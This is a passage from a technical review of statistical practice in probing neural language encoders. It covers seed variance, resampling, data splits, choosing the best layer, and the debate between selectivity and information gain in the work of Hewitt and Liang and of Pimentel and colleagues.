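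| The sample of labelled text and its split | Resample the test examples, use other splits or collect new text | Any claim that goes beyond one test set |
| The encoder's starting weights and data order | Pretrain the encoder with other seeds | Claims about an architecture or training method |
| The random labels of a control task | Draw a new table of labels and train new control probes | Claims about selectivity |
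| The weights of an untrained encoder | Draw more random networks | Claims about what training added |

A researcher who claims that the sixth layer of one published BERT model is better for tagging than the twelfth needs to test this with several probe seeds and resampled data. If the claim is that BERT's training method produces this pattern, the researcher also needs several encoders trained by that method.

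Some probes hardly depend on the seed. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so training to convergence on the same data gives the same probe from any starting point. MLP probes can reach different solutions from different starting points. Even with a fixed probe, numerical precision and batch size can slightly change the encoder's activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) studies this effect, but not the effect of changing the probe's seed.

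### Repeated runs in recent studies

Recent probing studies often train each probe with three to five seeds, and fewer retrain the encoder. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) did both, for small models of Othello and other simulated worlds. In most of its settings, refitting a linear probe with six to ten seeds moved the probe score by at most 0.0007. When it retrained the models, the standard deviation over three seeds was as high as 0.004.

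Larger variation is common. *SpanUQ* (2026) trained probes to detect uncertain passages in language models' answers, and their AUC had a standard deviation of up to 0.017 over five seeds. All five probes used the same test passages, so this figure excludes variation from the choice of passages.

In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in language models, the standard deviation of probe accuracy over three probe seeds ranged from 0 to 6.4 points, depending on the model. The 6.4 points came from the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, whose three accuracies were 60.4, 47.9 and 62.5 percent. The study divided the sum of squared deviations by three rather than two, and dividing by two would raise the 6.4 points to 7.9. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of only 48 examples. At 60 percent accuracy, a sample that small has a standard error of about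 7 points, so the choice of examples may matter as much as the seed.

Scores vary more when the test data differ from the training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used three seeds, which also set the data splits, for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The standard deviation of the AUC was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models, but about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B when the probes were tested on another dataset.

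*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports its main results from a single seed. In a check with five seeds, one probe's score on a different kind of task had a standard deviation of 0.10 on one dataset and 0.05 averaged over three. The paper cites this check as support for its single-seed results, but with a standard deviation of 0.05, two runs can easily differ by 0.1 by chance.

### A difference of 0.6 points

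Suppose a probe averages 97.2 percent on one layer and 96.6 percent on another, the same gap that Hewitt and Liang found between ELMo's layers, with five seeds each. If the standard deviation across seeds is *s* for both layers, the standard error of the difference is

*s* √(1/5 + 1/5)

A t-test divides the difference by this standard error. With ten runs in total, the result has to exceed 2.31 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

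| Seed standard deviation | Standard error | *t* | 95% interval for the difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 2.37 | 0.02 to 1.18 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 1.58 | −0.28 to 1.48 | 0.15 |

The difference barely passes with a standard deviation of 0.4 and fails with 0.6. Five runs are hardly enough to tell these two cases apart, because if their scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.15. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), which tests language models on psychiatric diagnosis, also advises caution about its intervals from five runs.

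Pairing the runs can help. If each seed also sets the data split, the researcher can use the same five splits for both layers and test the five differences. An unusually hard split then lowers both scores, so its effect on the difference mostly cancels out. With a standard deviation of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.8 between the layers' scores, the standard error falls from 0.38 to 0.17, and *t* is 3.5, above the threshold of 2.78 for five pairs.

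Adding seeds shrinks the standard error. With 100 seeds per layer and a standard deviation of 0.4 points, a gap of 0.12 points between two layers would be significant. But if all 200 probes share one encoder and one test set, the result may not hold for another encoder or other text.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that resampling only the test examples keeps the trained models fixed, so it can't show how the result would change in another training run. The paper therefore adds a separate term for variation between seeds. For setups that it trained only once, it uses the estimate from those it trained several times.

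### The extra noise in selectivity

The variance of selectivity includes the variance of both the task accuracy and the control accuracy:

Var(selectivity) = Var(task) + Var(control) − 2 Cov(task, control)

When the two probes have independent seeds and everything else stays fixed, the covariance is zero. If the standard deviation is 0.4 points for task accuracy and 0.6 for control accuracy, the standard deviation of selectivity is √(0.16 + 0.36), or 0.72 points. With five runs per layer, two layers would have to differ by about 1.05 points in selectivity to pass the t-test, compared with 0.58 points in task accuracy. The 5.4-point gap in selectivity between ELMo's layers would easily pass.

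Control runs should vary the random labels as well as the probe seed, because otherwise the standard deviation leaves out the effect of the labels. When comparing two layers, a researcher can use the same random labels for both in each run, so that part of the labels' effect cancels.

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) derives a similar result for the worst case. If finite training data can move each accuracy by at most *B* from the best that the probe family could reach, it can move selectivity by up to 2*B*.

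Few studies report how much their control scores vary. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) does, reporting an AUC of 0.500 ± 0.003 for random labels. But the probe scores at chance on this control, so the result gives little idea of how much scores vary on a control task that the probe can partly memorise.

### Twenty-five versions of BERT

Many studies of BERT use only the checkpoint (the saved weights) that Google released, so they can't separate the effects of BERT's design from chance effects of that one training run. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained and released 25 versions of the 12-layer BERT, each with its own starting weights and data order. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of these versions.

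They also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, a method for estimating uncertainty from both the encoders and the test examples. To use it for probing, a researcher makes a table of probe predictions with one row per test example and one column per encoder, then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 25 encoders at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw test examples in the same way, as many as the test set contains.
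3. Compute the accuracy of each drawn encoder on the drawn examples, and average over the encoders.
4. Repeat these steps, for example 1,000 times. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty of the original average.

If each encoder has several probes, the researcher averages their results within each encoder, because treating 25 encoders with five probes each as 125 independent runs would understate the uncertainty.

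To compare two conditions, the researcher computes the difference between them in each round. In a paired design, such as the same 25 encoders before and after extra training, both conditions use the same draws of encoders and examples. In an unpaired design, such as two separately trained sets of encoders, they share only the draws of examples. The p-value for an improvement is the share of rounds in which the difference is negative.

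Sellam and colleagues prove that the method is valid for large samples. Their proof splits the error into one part from the examples and another from the encoders, so the variance of the average accuracy is roughly

*A*/(number of examples) + *B*/(number of encoders)

where *A* is the variance between examples and *B* the variance between encoders. For a probe with 97 percent accuracy on 40,000 independent words, the first part gives a standard error of less than 0.09 points. If accuracy varies between encoders with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, five encoders give a standard error of 0.22. A larger test set would hardly help, but more encoders would.

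Sellam and colleagues applied the method to gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Each system was a small network on top of a frozen BERT encoder, much like an MLP probe, and they trained five for each encoder. The bias score was the correlation between a system's gender preferences for 60 occupations and the real share of men and women in those jobs. Accuracy was similar across encoders, at 62.6 ± 1.2 percent, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

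Most of that range came from pretraining. The average bias scores of the 25 encoders had a standard deviation of 0.11. When Sellam and colleagues instead averaged random groups of five scores, ignoring which encoder each came from, the standard deviation was only 0.05. A study of one encoder could therefore miss most of the variation, however many classifiers it trained.

They then compared two ways of reducing the bias by training on text with the pronouns' gender swapped. One adds some training on this text at the end, and the other uses it from the start. The bias score was 0.064 lower when the swapped text was used from the start, but this difference was not significant when they resampled both the encoders and the occupations (p = 0.132). The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the encoders and 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations.

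In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) also found that bias scores were unstable across five copies each of two sizes of BERT. In one test, the smaller copies preferred religious stereotypes in 68.9 percent of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points. After fine-tuning on a sentiment task, the copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Aribandi and colleagues advise researchers to limit conclusions from one checkpoint to that checkpoint. Their tests did not use trained probes, so they don't show how much probe accuracy varies.

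### Fifty Pythia runs

Probe scores were much more stable in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which trained Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds per size. With the original runs, this gives ten runs per size and fifty in all. The seed sets the starting weights and how the training text is divided into batches.

Linear probes tested the models at many points in training for seven properties, including parts of speech, grammatical relations, named entities and sentiment. Each probe took a learned mixture of all the layers as input, and its training penalised complexity. In general, scores began to rise after about 1,000 steps of model training, increased quickly until about 10,000 steps and then levelled off, although some fell again in the smallest models. This pattern was similar across seeds and model sizes,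 and the average correlation between the score curves of different sizes was 0.99.

Models with similar probe scores can still behave differently on individual examples. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often runs with different seeds gave the same answer to multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At the end of training, agreement was only about 0.5.

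Two of the ten runs at the largest model size were outliers. Their loss jumped suddenly during training, and their final accuracy on some tasks was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Their weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before their performance dropped. A study that used one of these ten runs at random would have had a one-in-five chance of picking an outlier. It is unclear how strongly this would have affected probing results, because Van der Wal and colleagues did not use probe scores to find the outliers and report those scores as averages over seeds.

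The stability may not extend to larger models or other measures. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights from eight seeds and found that accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly. Much of the variation remained when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. The paper did not measure probe scores, so the two results are compatible.

### Standard splits, random splits and new text

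Part-of-speech studies traditionally use a standard split of the Penn Treebank, with fixed sections for training and testing. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, retrained six taggers to see whether their ranking depended on that split. On the standard split, the Stanford tagger was 97.35 percent accurate and the LAPOS tagger 97.22 percent, a statistically significant difference. Across 20 random splits, the Stanford tagger was significantly better on only one and scored lower than LAPOS on two.

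Most of the other rankings held up, including all those with larger gaps. Gorman and Bedrick recommend testing on several random splits with a correction for multiple comparisons. The 20 results are not independent, because any two training sets share most of their sentences, so treating them as separate experiments would make the average look more precise than it is. Szymański and Gorman (2020) later proposed a Bayesian method that uses cross-validation on several datasets to estimate how likely one model is to beat another, or to be practically equivalent to it.

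*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) argues that random splits are too easy. They put sentences from the same source in both the training and test sets, so the test doesn't measure how well a system handles new text of the same kind. In one of the paper's two probing tasks, a logistic regression probe on BERT had to detect whether two adjacent words had been swapped. The probe removed 80.8 percent of the errors that guessing would make on random splits, but only 45.0 percent on new books. With two equally common answers, that means accuracy fell from about 90 to 73 percent.

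They also tried splits that made the test set unlike the training set, for example by putting all the longest sentences in it. On the swapped-word task, these splits gave a result of about 70 percent, which was closer to the result on new books but still too optimistic. They therefore recommend using several independent test sets, or deliberately biased splits if new data are unavailable.

Random splits show whether a difference in probe accuracy between two layers depends on which sentences of a corpus were used for training and testing. Even many random splits can't show whether the difference holds for text from outside that corpus.

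### How many test examples a comparison needs

Two probes tested on the same examples usually make many of the same mistakes. McNemar's test uses only the examples that exactly one probe gets right. If the first probe alone is right on *a* examples and the second alone on *b*, the test computes

χ² = (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*)

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 percent level. Suppose two probes differ by 0.6 points on 40,000 words, and exactly one of them is right on 2 percent of the words. Then *a* is 520, *b* is 280 and χ² is 72. With 1,000 words and the same percentages, the counts are 13 and 7, and χ² is only 1.8. The large test set shows that these two trained probes differ, but the difference could still disappear with other seeds.

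Zhu and colleagues used this test to estimate power, the probability of detecting a real difference. The usual target is 80 percent. For a task on verb tense, 1,024 test sentences were too few to distinguish BERT from averaged GloVe vectors, but 4,096 were enough. When they compared logistic regression with a small MLP at detecting swapped words from BERT's vectors, even 16,384 test sentences were too few to distinguish the two probes. They conclude that collecting more data for such a comparison is pointless.

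They also propose a formula for choosing the size of the training set after a small pilot study. It uses a bound on how far a trained probe's accuracy can be from the best possible. If the probes' accuracies differ by *d* in the pilot, the bound should be at most *d*/2. With their settings for BERT, this requires about 384/*d*² training examples. A difference of 0.6 percentage points (*d* = 0.006) would require more than ten million, far more than the Penn Treebank contains.

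The formula is not a reliable guide. For the BERT and GloVe comparison, it gave a sample size of about 300,000 after one pilot and 4.6 million after another, although about 16,000 examples were enough in practice. Zhu and colleagues also miscount the possible probes. For a probe with 769 weights, each with 2³² possible values, they use 2³² × 769 instead of (2³²)⁷⁶⁹. The recommended sizes therefore lack the guarantee that the bound is meant to provide. The power estimates come from simulations, so this error does not affect them.

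### Choosing the best layer

Studies often probe every layer and report the highest score, which tends to be too high because noise has usually raised it. If 12 layers are equally good and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the highest score will be about 0.65 points above the true value on average, which is more than the gap between ELMo's layers. Neighbouring layers usually have correlated errors, so the overestimate is often smaller in practice.

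*Valuing Winners* (2026) studies the same bias in randomised experiments. The bias is largest when samples are small, noise is high and the best options are nearly tied. Using separate data to choose the winner and to estimate its score nearly removes it, but leaves less data for each step.

A researcher can choose which layer to probe using validation data, then score that layer once on the test data. When *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* did this for networks trained on brain recordings, the reported peak fell by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, a middle layer had seemed better than the output layer only because it had been chosen using the test data. *Character Information in Language Models* found a much smaller bias, between 0.001 and 0.019, when choosing among 12 layers.

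The best layer is also uncertain. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) chose the layer separately in each of 50 data splits, without using the test examples. It chose layer 30 most often, but in only 16 splits, and layer 29 in 13. The final AUC was still stable, at 0.881 ± 0.008. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the three best layers of each model differed by less than 0.015. Such results support a claim about a range of layers better than a claim about a single layer.

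Testing many layers also produces false positives. If 12 layers carry no signal and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes at the 5 percent level is 46 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method, which is less strict, compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Comparing every pair among 12 layers takes 66 tests, so the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0008, far lower than the 0.045 in the earlier example.

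A correction for multiple comparisons must count every comparison the researcher planned, because counting only those that looked promising makes it too lenient. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) applied Holm's method to 18 comparisons chosen before the results were known. One comparison had seemed clear with two sets of features, but it was not significant with either after the correction.

Permutation tests can account for the search over layers. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) used one for probes that tell true statements from false ones. It randomly swapped the labels within pairs of statements, repeated the whole search over 29 layers and recorded the highest score. None of the 200 permuted searches matched the highest score from the real labels, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or 0.005. Each search uses the same swapped labels for every layer, so the test accounts for the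 correlation between layers and needs no further correction for the number of layers.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) applied a similar test to find which of 32 layers affected a model's treatment of demographic groups. In three cases, the layer with the largest average effect failed the test, while another layer with a smaller but steadier effect passed.

With few examples, testing on held-out data is essential even for a single layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had only 100 examples for a probe with 8,192 inputs, so the probe could fit almost any labels perfectly. The paper chose the penalty on the probe's weights without using the test examples, and reran the whole procedure on shuffled labels 200 times per layer. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201. Because each layer has its own test, a result can therefore pass a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level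 only if at most ten layers are tested.

Researchers can also select among seeds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained each probe with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. Another 100 seeds would probably produce a different best seed with a different test score. An ordinary bootstrap over the 100 results underestimates this uncertainty, because the original best seed appears in about 63 percent of the resamples and is selected each time. The study therefore added small random changes to the resampled validation and test scores before selecting the best seed in each resample.

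## The dispute over separating the probe's learning from the representation

When a probe scores well, Hewitt and Liang ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has just learned the task. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. They define probing as measuring how much information a representation carries about a property, and on that definition a probe that learns the task better gives a better measurement. But they prove that this information is the same for every encoder that keeps its input intact. Such encoders can differ only in ease of extraction, meaning how much data or how complex a probe it takes to read the property from their representations.

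### The case for the best-performing probe

The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a label is the uncertainty about it before one has seen anything, in bits:

H(*T*) = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*)

If half the tokens of "play" are nouns and half are verbs, the entropy of the tag is 1 bit. Suppose an encoder gives these tokens one of two vectors, A or B, equally often. Of the tokens with vector A, 90 percent are nouns, and of those with vector B, 90 percent are verbs. Someone who knows the vector is still uncertain by 0.47 bits, which is the conditional entropy H(*T* | *R*). Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

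I(*T*;*R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Pimentel and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Probing asks how much a representation *R* reveals about a property *T*, and mutual information is the natural measure of this.
2. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but a probe estimates them. Its cross-entropy, the average surprise at the correct labels under its estimates, is never lower than H(*T* | *R*). Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(*T*) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information.
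3. The bound falls short by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. The better the probe, the tighter the bound.
4. Researchers should therefore use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex it is. There is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the property.

In the example, a probe that gives the likelier tag a probability of 70 percent has a cross-entropy of 0.64 bits. The bound is then 0.36 bits, 0.17 too low. With a probe that gives that tag 90 percent, the bound reaches the full 0.53 bits. Both probes are 90 percent accurate, so the difference does not show up in their accuracy.

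Steps 2 and 3 are mathematically sound if the cross-entropy is averaged over the true distribution rather than the training examples. The dispute is about step 1. A probe that memorises the tags of thousands of words gets closer to the true probabilities, so memorising improves the measurement by this standard. Hewitt and Liang want to know how much of the probe's score comes from memorising.

### Control functions and gain

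Pimentel and colleagues agree that a probe's score needs a baseline, but they would change the representation instead of the labels. A control function **c** removes chosen information from a representation. Their control function identifies the word type from the contextual vector and looks up a fixed vector for that type. This removes the context but keeps the real labels, so "play" can still be labeled a noun or a verb.

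The gain is the information that the control function removes:

*G* = I(*T*;*R*) − I(*T*;**c**(*R*)) = H(*T* | **c**(*R*)) − H(*T* | *R*)

It equals the conditional mutual information between property and representation, given the control:

I(*T*;*R* | **c**(*R*)) = H(*T* | **c**(*R*)) − H(*T* | *R*, **c**(*R*))

Since **c**(*R*) is computed from *R*, it adds no information once *R* is known, so the last term equals H(*T* | *R*) and the two expressions are identical. The gain is therefore the information the vector provides about the tag when the word is already known, and it can't be negative. In the "play" example every token is the same word, so the gain is the full 0.53 bits.

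To estimate the gain, a researcher trains one probe on *R* and another on **c**(*R*), then subtracts the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's.

### Results for eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT. Their probes predicted parts of speech and dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and its parent. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. One control function returned fastText vectors, and the other returned a one-hot vector, which identifies the word type but carries no information about its spelling or use.

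The table gives the estimated gains in bits, with the gain over fastText also as a percentage of the label's entropy.

| Language | Training tokens (tags) | Tags: gain over fastText | Tags: gain over one-hot | Dependency labels: gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.44 | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.25 | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 203,762 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.41 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
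| Finnish | 162,584 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.54 | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.26 | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.82 | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.74 | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 6,329 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.99 | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.51 | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 37,769 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.52 | 0.05 (1.2%) |
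| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.22 | 0.30 (8.0%) |

BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages, and on dependency labels in every language, but by at most about 12 percent. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that multilingual BERT does not seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline, and that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of what context contributes.

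The percentages understate BERT's lead because they are shares of the total entropy, most of which fastText already removes. For English dependency labels, fastText leaves 1.00 bits of uncertainty and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes 55 percent of the uncertainty that fastText leaves. Accuracy rises from 78 percent with fastText to 91 percent with BERT. In Turkish, BERT's lead is small by any measure, since fastText leaves 1.17 bits and BERT leaves 1.12.

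### Why an estimated gain can be negative

True gains are never negative, but each of the two probes falls short of the true probabilities by some KL divergence. Write KLᵣ for the shortfall of the probe on BERT's vectors and KL꜀ for that of the control probe. Then

estimated gain = true gain − KLᵣ + KL꜀

The Turkish estimate of −0.13 bits means that the probe on BERT fell short by at least 0.13 bits more than the probe on fastText. Pimentel and colleagues blame the finite training set. A probe on BERT's vectors has to learn to find the relevant features, and 38,000 tokens may be too few.

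The estimates can also be too high. A one-hot vector identifies the word exactly, so a fastText vector, which is computed from the word, can't carry more information. The true gain over one-hot vectors therefore can't exceed the true gain over fastText, but the estimated gain over one-hot vectors is larger in all eleven languages. This is probably because a probe on one-hot vectors learns nothing about words missing from its training set, while a probe on fastText vectors can use their spelling.

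These figures therefore depend heavily on what the probes could learn from each treebank. The argument for the tightest bound doesn't help, because the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the problem but offer no remedy. Conditional probing reduces the problem by giving one probe both inputs.

### The same information as the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues also prove that BERT's output for a sentence *S* carries exactly as much information about any property as the sentence itself. They assume that BERT never gives the same vector to two tokens in different sentences or positions. BERT then maps sentences one-to-one onto sequences of vectors, so an inverse function BERT⁻¹ exists. Processing can't add information, which gives

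I(*T*;*S*) ≥ I(*T*;BERT(*S*)) ≥ I(*T*;BERT⁻¹(BERT(*S*))) = I(*T*;*S*)

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal.

They defend the assumption by arguing that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to share a vector. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, since an encoder that returned the same vector for every sentence would also map countably many sentences into an uncountable space. The later proof by Nikolaou and colleagues covers left-to-right transformers but not BERT.

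In those left-to-right models, the assumption fails for single tokens. A token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so "play" gets the same vector in "the play ended" and "the play began". The full sequence of vectors still determines the sentence, but a probe that reads one token's vector can use only the text up to that token.

Pimentel and colleagues also set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Nikolaou and colleagues tested one form of limited precision by storing the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in 4 bits each. They still recovered 50 ten-token prompts without error from the hidden states at every position.

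If the theorem's assumption holds, a perfect probe measures the language and not the encoder. Its gain over word identity *W* is

I(*T*;*S*) − I(*T*;*W*) = I(*T*;*S* | *W*)

which is how much the sentence reveals about a word's tag beyond the word itself. Nothing in this formula refers to BERT. Better probes bring the estimate closer to a number that is the same for every lossless encoder, including left-to-right transformers with random weights. Any differences that researchers find between such encoders come from the ways in which real probes fall short.

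Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and suggest that future work should define ease of extraction rigorously, but they don't attempt a definition themselves. They point out that counting a probe's layers doesn't adequately measure this, because an MLP with one hidden layer can represent almost any function if the layer is large enough.

### Two sources of low cross-entropy

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction. They rearrange the same equations to give

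cross-entropy = H(*T*) − I(*T*;*R*) + KL

and argue that a low cross-entropy can come either from a representation rich in information or from a low KL divergence, which they take to mean that the probe has learned the task.

A low KL divergence isn't enough for a good score. If the representation carries no information, even a perfect probe has a cross-entropy of H(*T*), the same as predicting from label frequencies alone. The decomposition is more useful for comparisons. If two encoders carry the same information, any difference between their probes' cross-entropies is a difference in KL divergence.

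KL divergence also doesn't capture what Hewitt and Liang mean by a probe learning the task. A probe that reads the tag from a single direction in the vectors and a probe that memorises the tags of 10,000 words can both bring the divergence close to zero, although they differ in how much they had to learn from their labels.

The label's entropy also affects the score. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with an example, stated here in whole numbers. Suppose a representation is a number from 1 to 10, all equally likely. If the label is always 0, a probe makes no errors, though the representation carries no information about the label. If the label equals the representation half the time and is otherwise 0, the probe makes many errors, though the representation carries 1.66 bits of information about the label. Raw scores on tasks with different label entropies therefore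 don't reliably show how much information a representation carries about each label.

### Whether selectivity and gain are equivalent

Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity and gain are nearly the same criterion for choosing a probe. They measure selectivity as control-task cross-entropy minus real-task cross-entropy. With *C* for the control label, this expands to

selectivity = H(*C*) − H(*T*) − I(*C*;*R*) + I(*T*;*R*) + KL꜀ − KLᵣ

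where KL꜀ is now the shortfall of the control-task probe. They take the control label to be independent of the representation, so that I(*C*;*R*) is constant. Selectivity then equals I(*T*;*R*) plus a constant and a difference between two KL divergences. The error in the estimated gain is also a difference between two KL divergences. In an appendix they conclude that, with perfect randomisation, the two errors differ only by irrelevant terms.

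Hewitt and Liang's control labels are not independent of the representation. Each word type has one label, so any vector that reveals the word also reveals the label. If the labels were independent, no probe could do better on average than guessing the most common one, but Hewitt and Liang's MLP scored 92.8 percent. When the vector identifies the word, I(*C*;*R*) equals H(*C*), and the formula reduces to

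selectivity = KL꜀ − real-task cross-entropy

The general form of Zhu and Rudzicz's error still holds, because I(*C*;*R*) is the same for every probe on a given representation, but the equivalence fails because KL꜀ varies from probe to probe. KL꜀ measures how badly the probe memorises the random labels, which is what a control task is meant to test. Suppose a linear probe and an MLP both have a cross-entropy of 0.1 bits on the real task, and 1.2 and 0.3 bits respectively on the control task. Their selectivities are 1.1 and 0.2 bits, though they extract the same amount of information about the real labels.

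The appendix makes a similar assumption about gain, that the real tag is independent of the control vector. This is also wrong when each word type has a single vector, since Pimentel and colleagues' one-hot control left only 0.64 of the 3.61 bits of entropy in English tags.

Selectivity and gain both subtract the same real-task cross-entropy from the cross-entropy of a control. In selectivity, the control is a probe that predicts random labels, and in gain it is a probe that predicts the real tags from the word alone. A probe that is good at memorising words should do well on both controls, so the criteria may often agree, but they are not guaranteed to.

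Independence would hold if every token had its own random label and its own random control vector. The best control probe could then predict only label frequencies, and both criteria would rank probes by their cross-entropy on the real task. Zhu and Rudzicz advise against relying on that cross-entropy alone. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which Zhu co-authored, describes the two criteria as equivalent under idealised randomisation.

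Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the criteria in practice. They trained MLPs on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by selectivity in accuracy and by gain in cross-entropy. For comparison, they also correlated each criterion measured in accuracy with the same criterion measured in cross-entropy. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

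| Language | Selectivity and gain | Selectivity: accuracy and cross-entropy | Gain: accuracy and cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

They conclude that the criteria "highly agree" because the correlations match the yardsticks. But with correlations of 0.09 to 0.16, a probe's rank on one criterion barely predicts its rank on the other. The similarly low yardsticks show only that accuracy and cross-entropy rank these probes very differently. For example, a probe that becomes overconfident can keep the same accuracy while its cross-entropy gets much worse.

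The theory concerns selectivity and gain when both are measured in cross-entropy. Zhu and Rudzicz computed both quantities but did not report the correlation between them. They did report that the criteria support similar rules of thumb, such as using a small weight decay and not stopping training too early. The criteria could agree on such rules and still correlate weakly if many of the settings perform about equally well.

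### Disagreements about goals and about facts

| | Hewitt and Liang | Pimentel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the baseline changes | The labels | The representation |
| What it keeps | The representation and the kind of probe | The real labels |
| Choice of probe | Accurate and selective | The best-performing probe for each input |
| What a score of zero means | The probe predicts random labels as well as real ones | The context adds nothing to the word |

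Zhu and Rudzicz would accept either baseline if it is properly randomised.

Researchers disagree about whether memorising should count against a probe because they have different goals, and no experiment can show which goal is right. On ELMo's first layer, the MLP and the linear probe were almost equally accurate, but the MLP learned far more of the random labels. A researcher who wants to know how much part-of-speech information can be extracted should use whichever probe has the lower cross-entropy, while one who wants to know whether ELMo had already separated the tags has reason to prefer the linear probe. Neither baseline isolates what ELMo's training added, because that requires a comparison with an untrained encoder.

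Pimentel and colleagues use the rule that processing can't add information to conclude that all lossless encoders are equally informative. Garg puts the rule to more practical use by setting an upper limit to compare a probe's score with.

Another open disagreement is factual, and concerns whether a more selective probe or a more accurate one reflects the encoder more faithfully when the two differ, as they may on company names. One could test this by building an encoder to represent known features and checking which probes identify them correctly, but neither paper does so.

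### Limiting the data instead of the probe

A year later, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the argument. They observe that with unlimited data and computation there would be no point in using pretrained encoders at all. Their new measure, Bayesian mutual information, depends on the labelled data *d* that a learner has seen:

I(*R* → *T* | *d*) = H(*T* | *d*) − H(*T* | *R*, *d*)

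Both terms on the right are now cross-entropies, computed from the learner's predictions after seeing *d*. In their experiments the measure starts at zero when there are no data. With enough data it approaches the true mutual information, if the learner's family of functions includes the true probabilities. In between, it shows how quickly a representation becomes useful. Processing a sentence can increase the measure, so BERT's vectors can be more informative than the raw sentence. The measure can also be negative if the representation misleads a learner with few examples.

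Pimentel and Cotterell tested five kinds of vectors in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using 50 training sets ranging from one example to a whole treebank. On English parts of speech, random word vectors needed far more data than fastText but slowly approached its score. The theory predicts this because both inputs identify the word. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, made information easiest to extract in English. With very few examples of dependency labels, BERT and its relatives gave negative values, while fastText gave positive ones.

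The negative values may come partly from an approximation to Bayesian learning. A fully Bayesian learner averages over all the probes that fit the data, weighted by their plausibility. Pimentel and Cotterell could not compute this average for MLPs, so they used the single most plausible probe, which is more prone to overconfidence.

This approach moves Pimentel closer to Hewitt and Liang, since both now penalize what a probe must learn from its labels. But Hewitt and Liang restrict the probe, while Pimentel and Cotterell consider such limits arbitrary and restrict the data instead. Voita and Titov's description length, a related measure, is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels.

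### Judging the representation and probe together

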